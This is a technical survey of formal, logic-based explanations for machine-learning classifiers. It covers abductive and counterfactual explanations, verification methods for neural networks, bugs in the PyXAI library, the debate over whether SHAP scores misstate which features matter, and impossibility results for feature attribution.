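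A contrastive explanation lists the features to change. A *counterfactual explanation* also gives their new values, such as the £45,000 income in the rejected loan applicant's case. In both cases, the guarantee applies only to the input being explained. By the time the applicant earns £45,000, her debts and years in work will probably have changed too, and the model may reject her again.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the guarantee from one input to a region of inputs. The method finds a contrastive explanation and a changed input, then computes an abductive explanation for the changed input's prediction. For example, the three-feature model outputs 0 at (1, 0, 0). Changing x2 gives (1, 1, 0), where the model outputs 1, and {1, 2} is an abductive explanation of that output. The recipient then learns that if x2 changes to 1 and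 x1 stays at 1, the model will output 1, whatever the value of x3.

They ran this on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, once with boosted trees (which add up the scores of many small decision trees) and once with small neural networks. It succeeded every time, taking an average of 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks. The median explanation changed one feature. But for the networks, the recipient also had to keep an average of about 21 features fixed, in datasets averaging 27 features, so the guaranteed region is often narrow.

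### Which models are cheap to explain

For a single decision tree, computing one abductive explanation is easy. After freeing a feature, the algorithm only has to check whether the remaining fixed values allow a path to any leaf with a different prediction. Marques-Silva also lists naive Bayes and monotone classifiers among the easy cases.

A logical explanation is worth computing even for a decision tree that a person can read. Suppose a tree for the three-feature model tests x2 first, then x3 if x2 = 0, and finally x1. For the input (1, 0, 1), the path is "x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x1 = 1", but x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 are enough to guarantee the output, so x2 = 0 is redundant. Marques-Silva reports that decision tree paths can contain arbitrarily many redundant features.

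For random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, finding one abductive explanation is computationally hard, meaning that no known method is fast in the worst case. Marques-Silva argues that worst cases don't predict practical performance well, because SAT solvers have improved enormously. Results for tree ensembles support this. In experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues on boosted-tree models with 50 trees per class, finding one abductive explanation took a median of 0.27 seconds on a laptop.

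Neural networks are the main obstacle. The networks in the same experiments had 24 neurons in total across two hidden layers. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) sees no observable improvement since 2019 in computing network explanations that hold for all inputs.

Finding the smallest explanation is even harder. *ExplAIner* (2026) describes an instance with four features that has one abductive explanation of two features and another of three. The deletion algorithm may return either, depending on the order in which it tests the features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the smallest explanation for a general neural network can take exponentially many queries to a verifier, each of which is already hard to answer.

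Neural additive models are an exception. They compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results, so one can calculate how far each feature could push the output against the prediction if it were free to vary. One can then free the features with the smallest effects first, stopping before their combined effect could change the prediction. The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of features. But Refaeli and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears once the functions may combine even a small fixed number of features. They recover it for models with few overlapping combinations, or by using a stricter definition of sufficiency that may keep more features than necessary.

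### Recent routes for neural networks

Most work on larger networks offers only a local guarantee, meaning that the explanation holds for inputs within some distance ε of the instance, such as images in which no pixel changes by more than ε. Each step then checks whether the network has an adversarial example (a slightly altered input that it classifies differently) in which the fixed pixels are unchanged. Verification tools already exist for almost exactly this problem.

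Because the weaker guarantee covers only inputs within ε of the image, the abductive explanation is the empty set if the network has no adversarial example in that range, even though the prediction depends on the pixels. The size of an explanation also depends on ε, so sizes are comparable only at the same ε.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the time by working on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and track the error, so that the small network outputs a range that always contains the original's output. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the small network, it is sufficient for the original. A set that is insufficient for the small network may still be sufficient for the original, because merging can introduce counterexamples. When the check fails, the method therefore splits some neurons again and repeats it. If allowed to finish, it finds the same explanation as the ordinary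 deletion algorithm, but in 41% less time for the digits, 36% less for the photographs and 56% less for the traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the average explanation had 204 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the ordinary algorithm.

The deletion algorithm is also slow because it has to check features one at a time. In the three-feature example, either x2 or x3 can be freed, but not both, so checking them separately and then freeing both would be a mistake. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by computing an upper limit on how far each feature could push the output towards another class. If the limits for a batch of features add up to less than the prediction's margin, the method can free the whole batch at once. With fewer features left, it can calculate tighter limits and try again.

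They compared FAME with VeriX+, the leading earlier method, on four networks. The table shows the average number of features in an explanation and the average time.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s |
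| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and found smaller explanations for three of them. Its explanations are sufficient but not always minimal, because the limits it uses are conservative. They can still be smaller than the minimal sets from VeriX+, since a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest one. For the second network, running VeriX+ on FAME's explanations reduced them from 122 features to 114, with a total time of 34 seconds.

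The paper's claim of consistently smaller explanations is too strong, given the result on the third network. FAME's quick first round had reported only 243 features there, which is hard to reconcile with a refinement that is supposed only to remove features. The speed gains are convincing, but all four networks are small by current standards, and so is the larger image classifier that Boumazouza and colleagues also tested.

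### Explanations from samples

Another way to avoid the heavy computation is to ignore the model's internals and use a sample of its inputs and outputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features gets the same prediction as the instance. This works for any model, including one whose internals a company won't disclose.

A logical explanation computed from a sample is guaranteed to hold only for that sample. If the sample for the three-feature model contains every input except (1, 0, 0), then x1 = 1 looks sufficient when it isn't. How far the explanation holds beyond the sample is a statistical question.

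### Drawbacks and replies

The number of explanations can become unmanageable. If a model takes a majority vote of nine yes-or-no features and all nine are yes, any five of them guarantee the result. That gives 126 abductive explanations, and nothing in the definition favors one over another. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) treats them as different ways to justify the same prediction. That is fair, but a recipient who sees only one may think it is the only one. Researchers respond by listing all the explanations where possible, reporting which features are relevant and which are necessary, or computing importance scores from the set of explanations.

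Explanations can also be too long to take in. The abductive explanations in the experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues averaged 9 features for boosted trees and almost 20 for networks, and those for images contain hundreds of pixels. One remedy is to require only that the prediction stay the same with, say, 95% probability. This gives up certainty and requires an assumption about how likely each input is, which the strict definition does not need.

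It also undermines the deletion algorithm, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. At (1, 0, 0) the three-feature model outputs 0, as it does for five of its eight possible inputs, so fixing nothing would satisfy a 60% requirement. Fixing x1 would not, because only one of the four inputs with x1 = 1 has output 0. An algorithm that removes one feature at a time can therefore stop at a set that is larger than necessary.

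Another objection is that abductive explanations must hold even for inputs that never occur. A model's inputs may formally include a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and such a case could force an extra feature into the explanation. Marques-Silva proposes inferring constraints on the inputs and considering only inputs that satisfy them. This makes explanations shorter, but if the constraints wrongly exclude an input that can occur, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

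The constraints can also change which features are relevant. If x1 always equals x2 in the two-feature example, the input (0, 1) cannot occur, so fixing x2 = 1 becomes sufficient and x2 becomes relevant. The same correlation makes marginal and conditional SHAP scores differ. Someone must still choose which constraints to assume, though the logical account makes that choice explicit.

An explanation such as "age = 56 and height = 180 cm" covers very few people. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, prefer one that covers ages from 50 to 60 and heights from 175 to 185 cm. Earlier methods widened each range in small steps and checked the guarantee after every step. Rocha Filho and colleagues calculate each limit directly, but widening one feature's range as far as possible can leave little room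 for the others. Their second version therefore limits how far some ranges can widen at first. On 12 datasets, it covered up to 72.60% more instances than the direct version and took 55.65% more time.

### Bugs in the explainers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. PyXAI is a software library for explaining decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues present the library's explanations as faithful because they come from the model itself. In 2025 Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva reported that many of these explanations were wrong.

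PyXAI's developers accepted part of the criticism. In their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, they admit that the library mishandled ties in random forests, where equal numbers of trees vote for each class. Some of its proofs therefore concerned a slightly different model from the one in use. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, version 1.1.1 addresses the reported bugs.

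They attribute most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. Their example is a model that approves a drug for patients who are over 5 and either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the standard definition gives one explanation, "age = 25". PyXAI uses the conditions inside the trees and gives two: "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". Under the critics' definition the second is an error, because the patient's age alone is sufficient. But a doctor who knows that children must not take the drug can see from PyXAI's explanations that the model would approve it for a six-year-old, which "age = 25" does not show.

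The developers have a good case on this point, so a recipient has to know which definition of an explanation the guarantee refers to. Their case doesn't excuse the error with ties, which a user could not have noticed from the output. As a safeguard, a separate, formally verified program could check each explanation. When Marques-Silva surveyed the field in 2024, this work had covered only monotone classifiers, whose output never falls when a feature's value rises.

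## Do Shapley values misstate which features matter?

The attribution and logical accounts conflict on the two-feature example. SHAP gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1/4, yet x1 is the only relevant feature, meaning the only one that occurs in an abductive explanation. Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé have used cases like this to argue that SHAP scores mislead people.

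### The argument against SHAP scores

The argument of Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People read a SHAP score as a feature's importance for the prediction, and a score of 0 as no importance.
2. A relevant feature has some importance for the prediction, and an irrelevant feature has none.
3. In some models, a relevant feature has a SHAP score of 0 while an irrelevant feature has a score other than 0.
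4. Therefore, SHAP scores can mislead people about which features are important.

The dispute is about the second premise. The two-feature example proves the third. The first premise fairly describes how researchers have presented the scores, starting with Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, whose 2010 work preceded SHAP.

Marques-Silva and Huang defend it by pointing out that once the features in an abductive explanation are fixed, an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, add that a minimal change to the input that alters the prediction never changes an irrelevant feature. This adds little, because the features in such a change form a contrastive explanation, and contrastive explanations, taken together, contain the same features as abductive ones.

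In their example, a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model uses three features: whether the student is an honors student, whether their home is urban, and whether they study humanities, arts or sciences. It predicts one activity for every honors student. For other students it predicts none, unless they study arts. The table compares two versions of the model and gives the SHAP scores for an honors student from an urban home who studies sciences.

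| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for other arts students, non-urban home | 4 | 2 |
| Prediction for other arts students, urban home | 7 | 3 |
| SHAP score of being an honors student | 0 | 0.28 |
| SHAP score of an urban home | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| SHAP score of studying sciences | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Honors status alone guarantees the prediction in both versions, but SHAP ranks it least important in version A and most important in version B. The versions differ only in what they predict for students outside the honors program. Marques-Silva and Huang blame SHAP's averaging over all sets of fixed features and its use of the outputs' numerical size.

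### From Boolean classifiers to smooth models

The group began with Boolean classifiers, whose features and output are all 0 or 1. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four such features. In more than 99% of them, at least one irrelevant feature had a nonzero score. In more than 55%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest score of all. These are shares of functions, and a function may be counted because of just one of its 16 inputs. In no function did every relevant feature score 0 while every irrelevant feature had a nonzero score. This does happen in version A of the college's model, which has more than two outputs.

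Because these models could seem contrived, Huang and Marques-Silva also examined two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one from a textbook. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to the first tree (about 20%) and 82 of the 486 possible inputs to the second (about 17%). In five models they built from public datasets, this happened for 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs they tested. The percentages for the trees count every combination of feature values equally, however rare it is in practice.

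One input to the meningitis tree describes a patient over five years old who lives in a rural area and has neither vomiting nor petechiae (tiny spots on the skin). The prediction has two abductive explanations: age together with the rural area, and age together with the absence of vomiting. The SHAP score is 0.36 for age, and only 0.04 each for the area and the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae gets −0.14, although it is irrelevant. The negative score makes some sense, since petechiae would guarantee this prediction by themselves and their absence makes it less likely on average, but this patient would get the same prediction with or without them.

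Another objection is that averaging makes little sense when a model's outputs are classes that merely happen to have numbers. The two-feature example answers this, since its outputs can be real quantities. Létoffé and colleagues then dealt with the complaint that it has only three different outputs. They built a model with infinitely many, but its output jumps at certain points, so they went on to construct a Lipschitz-continuous one. This means that there is a constant C such that the output never changes by more than C times the change in the input. Both features range from 0 to 2, and the instance is again x1 = 1, x2 = 1. One version of the model has these outputs:

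| | x2 ≤ 1 | x2 ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 1 | x1 | x1 + 7(x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) |
| x1 ≥ 1 | 2x1 − 1 | x1 + (x1 − 1)(2 − x2) |

The formulas agree wherever two regions meet, so the function has no jumps. The output is 1 exactly when x1 = 1, which makes x1 the only relevant feature. Yet for every set of fixed features, the expected output is the same as in the two-feature example, so the SHAP scores are again 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. Létoffé and colleagues also sketch how to smooth out the remaining corners by replacing the function in a narrow strip around each corner with a polynomial that joins the rest and preserves the averages.

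These constructions show that neither continuity nor smoothness prevents the problem, but they don't show how common it is in the models people train. They also don't support the second premise, the one a defender of SHAP would reject.

### Two questions about one prediction

The main objection is that SHAP and relevance describe different things. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, while relevance concerns which features determine the prediction. A feature can therefore matter in one sense and not the other without either method being wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva state this objection themselves, in a list of criticisms that includes comments on their earlier papers, so its supporters might put it more strongly.

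The two-feature example illustrates the objection. As the SHAP calculation showed, learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output only while x1 is unknown. The score of 1/4 accurately reflects this behavior of the model, but it is useless to someone who wants to know what keeps the output at 1.

Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they cannot imagine any meaning for such scores that would not mislead a decision-maker. They also appeal to the axioms. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had explained one of their axioms to mean that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, and had promised that the contributions would reflect any effect the features might have on the output. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that the examples refute both claims if "influence" and "effect" have their ordinary meanings.

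The appeal to the no-influence axiom, also called the dummy axiom, is weaker than it looks because the axiom is about the value function, not the output itself. It doesn't apply to x2, since adding x2 to the empty set changes the expected output by 1/2. It doesn't apply to x1 either, because it doesn't imply that every feature with a score of 0 lacks influence. But the example does refute the promise about effects, since changing x1 from 1 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 3/2, and the score of 0 doesn't reflect this.

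Marques-Silva and Huang also go too far in calling an irrelevant feature "absolutely unimportant". If x1 changed to 0, x2 would determine whether the output became −1/2 or 3/2, which a person hoping for a higher output would want to know. They acknowledge that in the college's model, too, the other features determine the prediction once the student is no longer an honors student.

The critics have therefore shown that a score of 0 does not mean a feature is unimportant, and that a ranking by SHAP score can put the feature that determines the prediction last. This is a serious problem for anyone using the ranking to find the cause of an output. But the critics have not found a mistake in SHAP as a way to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features.

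*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) goes further and calls for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. It quotes other researchers who defend SHAP by pointing to its wide use and its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and it answers that popularity cannot establish rigor. This is right, although a discovery confirmed by other means would still be some evidence that the scores were useful. Whether a particular conclusion needs reassessment depends on whether the researchers who drew it treated the scores as differences from an average or as a list of what determined the output.

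### A different value function

The critics don't reject Shapley's formula. Like Sundararajan and Najmi, who are not part of the group, they trace the trouble to the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, propose replacing the expected output with

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

The idea comes from the study of voting. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by how often the voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Similarly, a feature gets credit here when adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. In the two-feature example, adding x1 does this whether it is added first or second, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

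The three-feature model from the discussion of logical explanations outputs 1 when x1 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. For the instance (1, 1, 1), there are six orders to consider:

| Order in which features join | Feature that makes the set sufficient |
|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x2 |
| x1, x3, x2 | x3 |
| x2, x1, x3 | x1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | x1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | x1 |
| x3, x2, x1 | x1 |

The scores are therefore 2/3 for x1 and 1/6 each for x2 and x3. The meningitis patient's abductive explanations have the same structure, so age gets 2/3, the rural area and the absence of vomiting get 1/6 each, and the absence of petechiae gets 0.

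Under this value function, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues had made this a requirement, so meeting it is not independent evidence that the new scores are better. The scores also work for classes without numerical values. They stay the same when other outputs change, as long as those outputs still differ from the one being explained. Honors status therefore scores 1 in both versions of the college's model.

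A drawback of this stability is that the corrected scores for the two-feature example would be the same if the output at (0, 1) were a million instead of 3/2. The scores are also never negative, so they can't show that a feature pushes the output down. And they don't explain why a prediction is above or below average, which SHAP is meant to do.

The corrected scores also depend on the tolerance. Létoffé and colleagues state a tolerance of 0.5 for the two-feature example, but by their own definition this makes x2 relevant too, and both features would then score 1/2. Their published result requires a smaller tolerance.

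Computing the scores exactly is NP-hard even for some kinds of Boolean circuit for which fast algorithms can compute SHAP scores. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tried a variant that needs less computation. It runs ordinary SHAP on a modified model that outputs 1 where the prediction stays the same and 0 elsewhere. In the two-feature example, this gives x1 a score of 1/2 and x2 a score of 0. They compared the variant with ordinary SHAP on six small trees from the group's earlier case studies. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances, and the variant never did. The variant isn't guaranteed to do as well elsewhere, because the modified model is a Boolean classifier, and the group had already found problems with SHAP on such classifiers.

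### Other scores built from logical explanations

A simpler approach is to count explanations. Formal feature attribution, which Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey proposed in 2023, scores a feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. The three-feature model has two such explanations, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, so x1 scores 1, and x2 and x3 score 1/2 each. Unlike Shapley values, these scores need not add up to a fixed total.

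In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) see a drawback in methods that give credit only for sufficiency. Two sets of features may both fail to guarantee the prediction, yet one may rule out more of the ways it could change. In the three-feature model, fixing x2 = 1 is not sufficient, but it rules out the change in which x2 and x3 both become 0. Their new scores, called AxFi, give credit for ruling out such changes.

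They define the value of a set of features by the contrastive explanations it blocks, which are those that share a feature with it. In the simplest version, each contrastive explanation has equal weight, and its credit is split equally among its features. The three-feature model has two contrastive explanations, {1} and {2, 3}, so x1 gets 1/2 of the credit and x2 and x3 get 1/4 each. The full version gives more weight to contrastive explanations that cover more prediction-changing inputs, but each covers only one here, so the result is the same.

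| Score | Two-feature example (x1, x2) | Three-feature model (x1, x2, x3) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all inputs equally likely | 0, 1/4 | 11/24, 1/12, 1/12 |
| Shapley value with the 1-or-0 value function | 1, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Formal feature attribution | 1, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| AxFi | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

All four methods rank the features of the three-feature model in the same order. They differ on whether x1 is twice, four times or five and a half times as important as x2, and nothing in the model determines which ratio is correct.

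The logical scores can be slow to compute. In experiments by Huang and colleagues with boosted trees on a vehicle dataset, AxFi and a weighted version of formal feature attribution took hundreds of thousands of times as long as SHAP. On single decision trees, both were much faster than SHAP, but only because SHAP's fast method for trees couldn't be used with the software that had trained the trees.

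### nuSHAP compared with SHAP

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, turned the 1-or-0 value function into a program called nuSHAP. It draws random orders of the features, adds the features one at a time, and records which one makes the set sufficient. With the settings they used, each estimated score had at least a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of the exact one. To save time, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, which in the experiments was the sample SHAP had drawn for its own calculation.

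They compared the two programs on 11 datasets with five kinds of model. They explained 50 predictions for each dataset, except for the MNIST digits, where they explained 20. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the top of two ranked lists. With their settings, half the weight goes to whether both lists have the same first feature, a quarter to how much the top two overlap, an eighth to the top three, and so on down to the top five.

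| Model | Dataset | Mean overlap | Mean overlap, ignoring the sign of SHAP scores | SHAP time (s) | nuSHAP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | adult | 0.37 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Logistic regression | corral | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Decision tree | iris | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Decision tree | mux6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| k-nearest neighbors | connect_4 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
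| k-nearest neighbors | spambase | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| k-nearest neighbors | spectf | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Boosted trees | clean1 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Boosted trees | coil2000 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Boosted trees | dna | 0.17 | 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| Neural network | MNIST | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

nuSHAP was faster on six datasets and slower on five. Its times may flatter it, because it reused inputs and outputs that SHAP had already collected.

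Marques-Silva and colleagues see essentially no correlation between the two rankings. This fairly describes the results for MNIST and coil2000, but not for iris or mux6. They are also surprised that the overlap never reaches 1. If the measure stops at the fifth feature, as it seems to, its weights add up to only 0.97, or 0.94 for a dataset like iris with four features. The highest overlaps they report for mux6 and iris are exactly 0.97 and 0.94, so the two rankings probably matched perfectly for some predictions.

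They reason that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, so the low overlaps show that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all of the tests. But the overlap would be just as low if SHAP had the right ranking and nuSHAP the wrong one. Counting every difference as SHAP's mistake assumes that importance means relevance, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The guarantee also holds only for the sample. If the sample for the three-feature model lacked (1, 0, 0), the one counterexample to x1 = 1, nuSHAP would give x1 a score of 1 and the other two features 0, although both are relevant. This could matter a great deal for MNIST, where about 2,930 images in the average sample represented all possible combinations of 784 pixels.

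Ties could lower the overlap further. If a prediction has only two relevant features, nuSHAP gives all the others a score of 0, so the choice of which ones rank third, fourth and fifth is arbitrary. Marques-Silva and colleagues do not explain how they ordered tied features.

A better test would compare each ranking with something independent of these scores, such as how well people perform a task with it. Agreement with another logical score can't show which ranking is right, because the logical scores also disagree with each other. Huang and colleagues applied the same overlap measure to AxFi and weighted formal feature attribution on data about repeat offenders, and the two often ranked different features at the top. For one person in that data, AxFi, weighted formal feature attribution and SHAP ranked the same four features highest (age, prison violations, prior convictions and whether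 the crime was against property), but in different orders.

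## How much can the explanation of one prediction reveal about the model?

People often use the explanation of one prediction to draw conclusions about others. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the model would output if she earned more. A doctor who sees a high attribution score for blood pressure may expect the patient's predicted risk to fall if their blood pressure falls. Such conclusions can be wrong even if the explanation is correct.

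The two-feature example is small enough to show what SHAP scores leave open. Suppose a recipient knows that the output at (1, 1) is 1 and that the SHAP scores are 0 and 1/4, but doesn't know the other three outputs. The model could be the original one, or it could be this alternative, which has the same scores:

| x1 | x2 | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
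| 0 | 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing x1 from 1 to 0 raises the output to 3/2 in the original model but lowers it to 1/2 in the alternative, and a reader can't tell from the scores which will happen.

### Attributions and random guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They treat the recipient as someone running a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income near the instance while the other features stay fixed, and the alternative that it falls. The recipient sees only the attribution, and then either rejects the null hypothesis or keeps it. Two probabilities measure how good the test is:

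- **Specificity** is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, for whichever model makes this probability lowest.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the least favorable model.

Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The theorem is that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

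specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Two models with a single feature, x, show why. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4, and the instance is x = 1.

| | Output for x from 0 to 2 | Output for x from 2 to 4 | Output at x = 1 | Average output | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | x | 2 | 1 | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| Model B | 2 − x | 2x − 4 | 1 | 3/2 | −1/2 |

With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Near x = 1, A's output rises with x and B's falls. If a recipient who sees the score −1/2 rejects the claim "the output rises" with probability p, they are right about A with probability 1 − p and about B with probability p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any p.

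The proof constructs such pairs for any two local behaviors. It starts with the desired behavior near the instance, then bends the function outside that neighborhood until the average produces the desired score. This works only if the baseline includes some values outside the neighborhood and the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions. Neural networks of moderate size can represent these functions, which have only two linear pieces outside the neighborhood.

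Models that behave identically near the instance can also have different scores. If A kept rising until x = 4, its score would be −1, even though A would be unchanged below x = 2. The plain gradient avoids this problem because it ignores distant inputs. It is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't guarantee this, however small the changes.

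The theorem concerns guarantees, so attributions could still work well on most models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against that. One is a calculation for the models axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time. This holds if the baseline averages zero, but their proposition omits that condition. With n = 2 and a baseline of 0.9, for example, the signs differ only about 1% of the time.

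The experimental evidence is stronger. Ten neural networks were trained on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and one feature was changed at a time by up to 10% of its range. The experiments tested whether attributions could predict which direction of change would increase the output, and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

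SHAP scores aren't meant to describe such small changes, but the results are strong evidence against treating a positive score as a reason to increase the feature.

### Querying the model directly

A recipient who can state the question precisely and run the model may not need an attribution. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% of its range can change the output by at least 0.01, and that the output never changes by more than the feature does, measured as a fraction of the feature's range. If some value in the 5% range changes the output by 0.01, then all values within 0.01 of it must change the output at least slightly. These values make up at least a fifth of the 5% range, so a query at a random value in that range has at most an 80% chance of missing them, and eleven such queries have over a 91% chance of finding a change. If the model ignores the feature, no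 query will show a change, so there are no false alarms.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. The same limit on how fast the output can change doesn't help SHAP, because the functions in their impossibility proof can also satisfy it. Queries are better here because they test the inputs in question, while SHAP combines outputs from many other inputs into one number.

The number of direct queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the paper's example requires roughly 20,000 queries to reach a sensitivity of 90%. SHAP also takes a lot of computation. In the tabular experiments, each explanation averaged over 500 sets of features and 100 background examples. The bigger obstacle for the loan applicant is that the bank may not let her query its model.

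### When an explanation is informative

Even if an attribution can't settle one particular question, it might reveal something else about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation supports any new conclusion about predictions for other inputs. They assume that the recipient knows which class F the model f belongs to, such as the class of all decision trees. For an instance x₀, they define two sets of functions:

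F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict for which the explanation of f at x₀ is also correct

An explanation that rules out at least one function makes F_explain smaller than F_predict, but the reduction can be too small to be useful. For example, a decision tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is 0 at x₀ therefore rules out only trees that split exactly there.

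They therefore use a stricter test, which considers the combinations of outputs that functions in F_predict can produce on n randomly drawn inputs. The explanation is *informative* if, with positive probability, there is at least one of these combinations that no function in F_explain can produce, and uninformative otherwise.

In the two-feature example, the prediction alone leaves three outputs unknown. Let c be the output at (1, 0). Given the SHAP scores, the output at (0, 1) must be c + 1/2 and the output at (0, 0) must be 3/2 − 2c, so only c is still unknown. The scores are informative, but the recipient still can't tell whether changing x1 would raise or lower the output. Being informative is therefore a weak requirement, which makes it more troubling when an explanation fails to meet it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail, for example by merely repeating the prediction.

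The results depend on what the recipient already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate, or a polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients |
| Marginal SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
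| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | a tree of any depth |
| Some input with a different class | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a function that changes at a limited rate if the recipient also learns its score at the new input |
| The closest input with a different class | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

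The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that the scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore put a tiny box around each sampled input, assign any output inside that box, and adjust the outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same, without changing any of the SHAP scores.

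This works even for sums of one-feature trees, where a feature's SHAP score is its tree's output minus that tree's average. There is an exception when outputs have a fixed maximum and the scores imply that the average output equals it, because the model must then output the maximum almost everywhere.

Limited depth changes the result because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. A large enough sample can use all of them, leaving none for adjusting the tree's average.

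When features are correlated, SHAP can be uninformative even for simple models, because marginal SHAP scores also depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. Günther and colleagues prove this for two features that are always equal in the data, using functions on a grid that are already known to have an average output of 0.

### Does a logical guarantee escape?

An anchor's precision is the share of inputs satisfying its rule that get the same prediction as the instance. If the precision is 99%, a deep tree can still assign any combination of classes to a finite sample of inputs, because the exceptions can be confined to tiny regions. If the precision is exactly 1, the whole region the rule covers has one class, apart from exceptions with zero probability. The recipient then knows the class of any of the random inputs that fall there.

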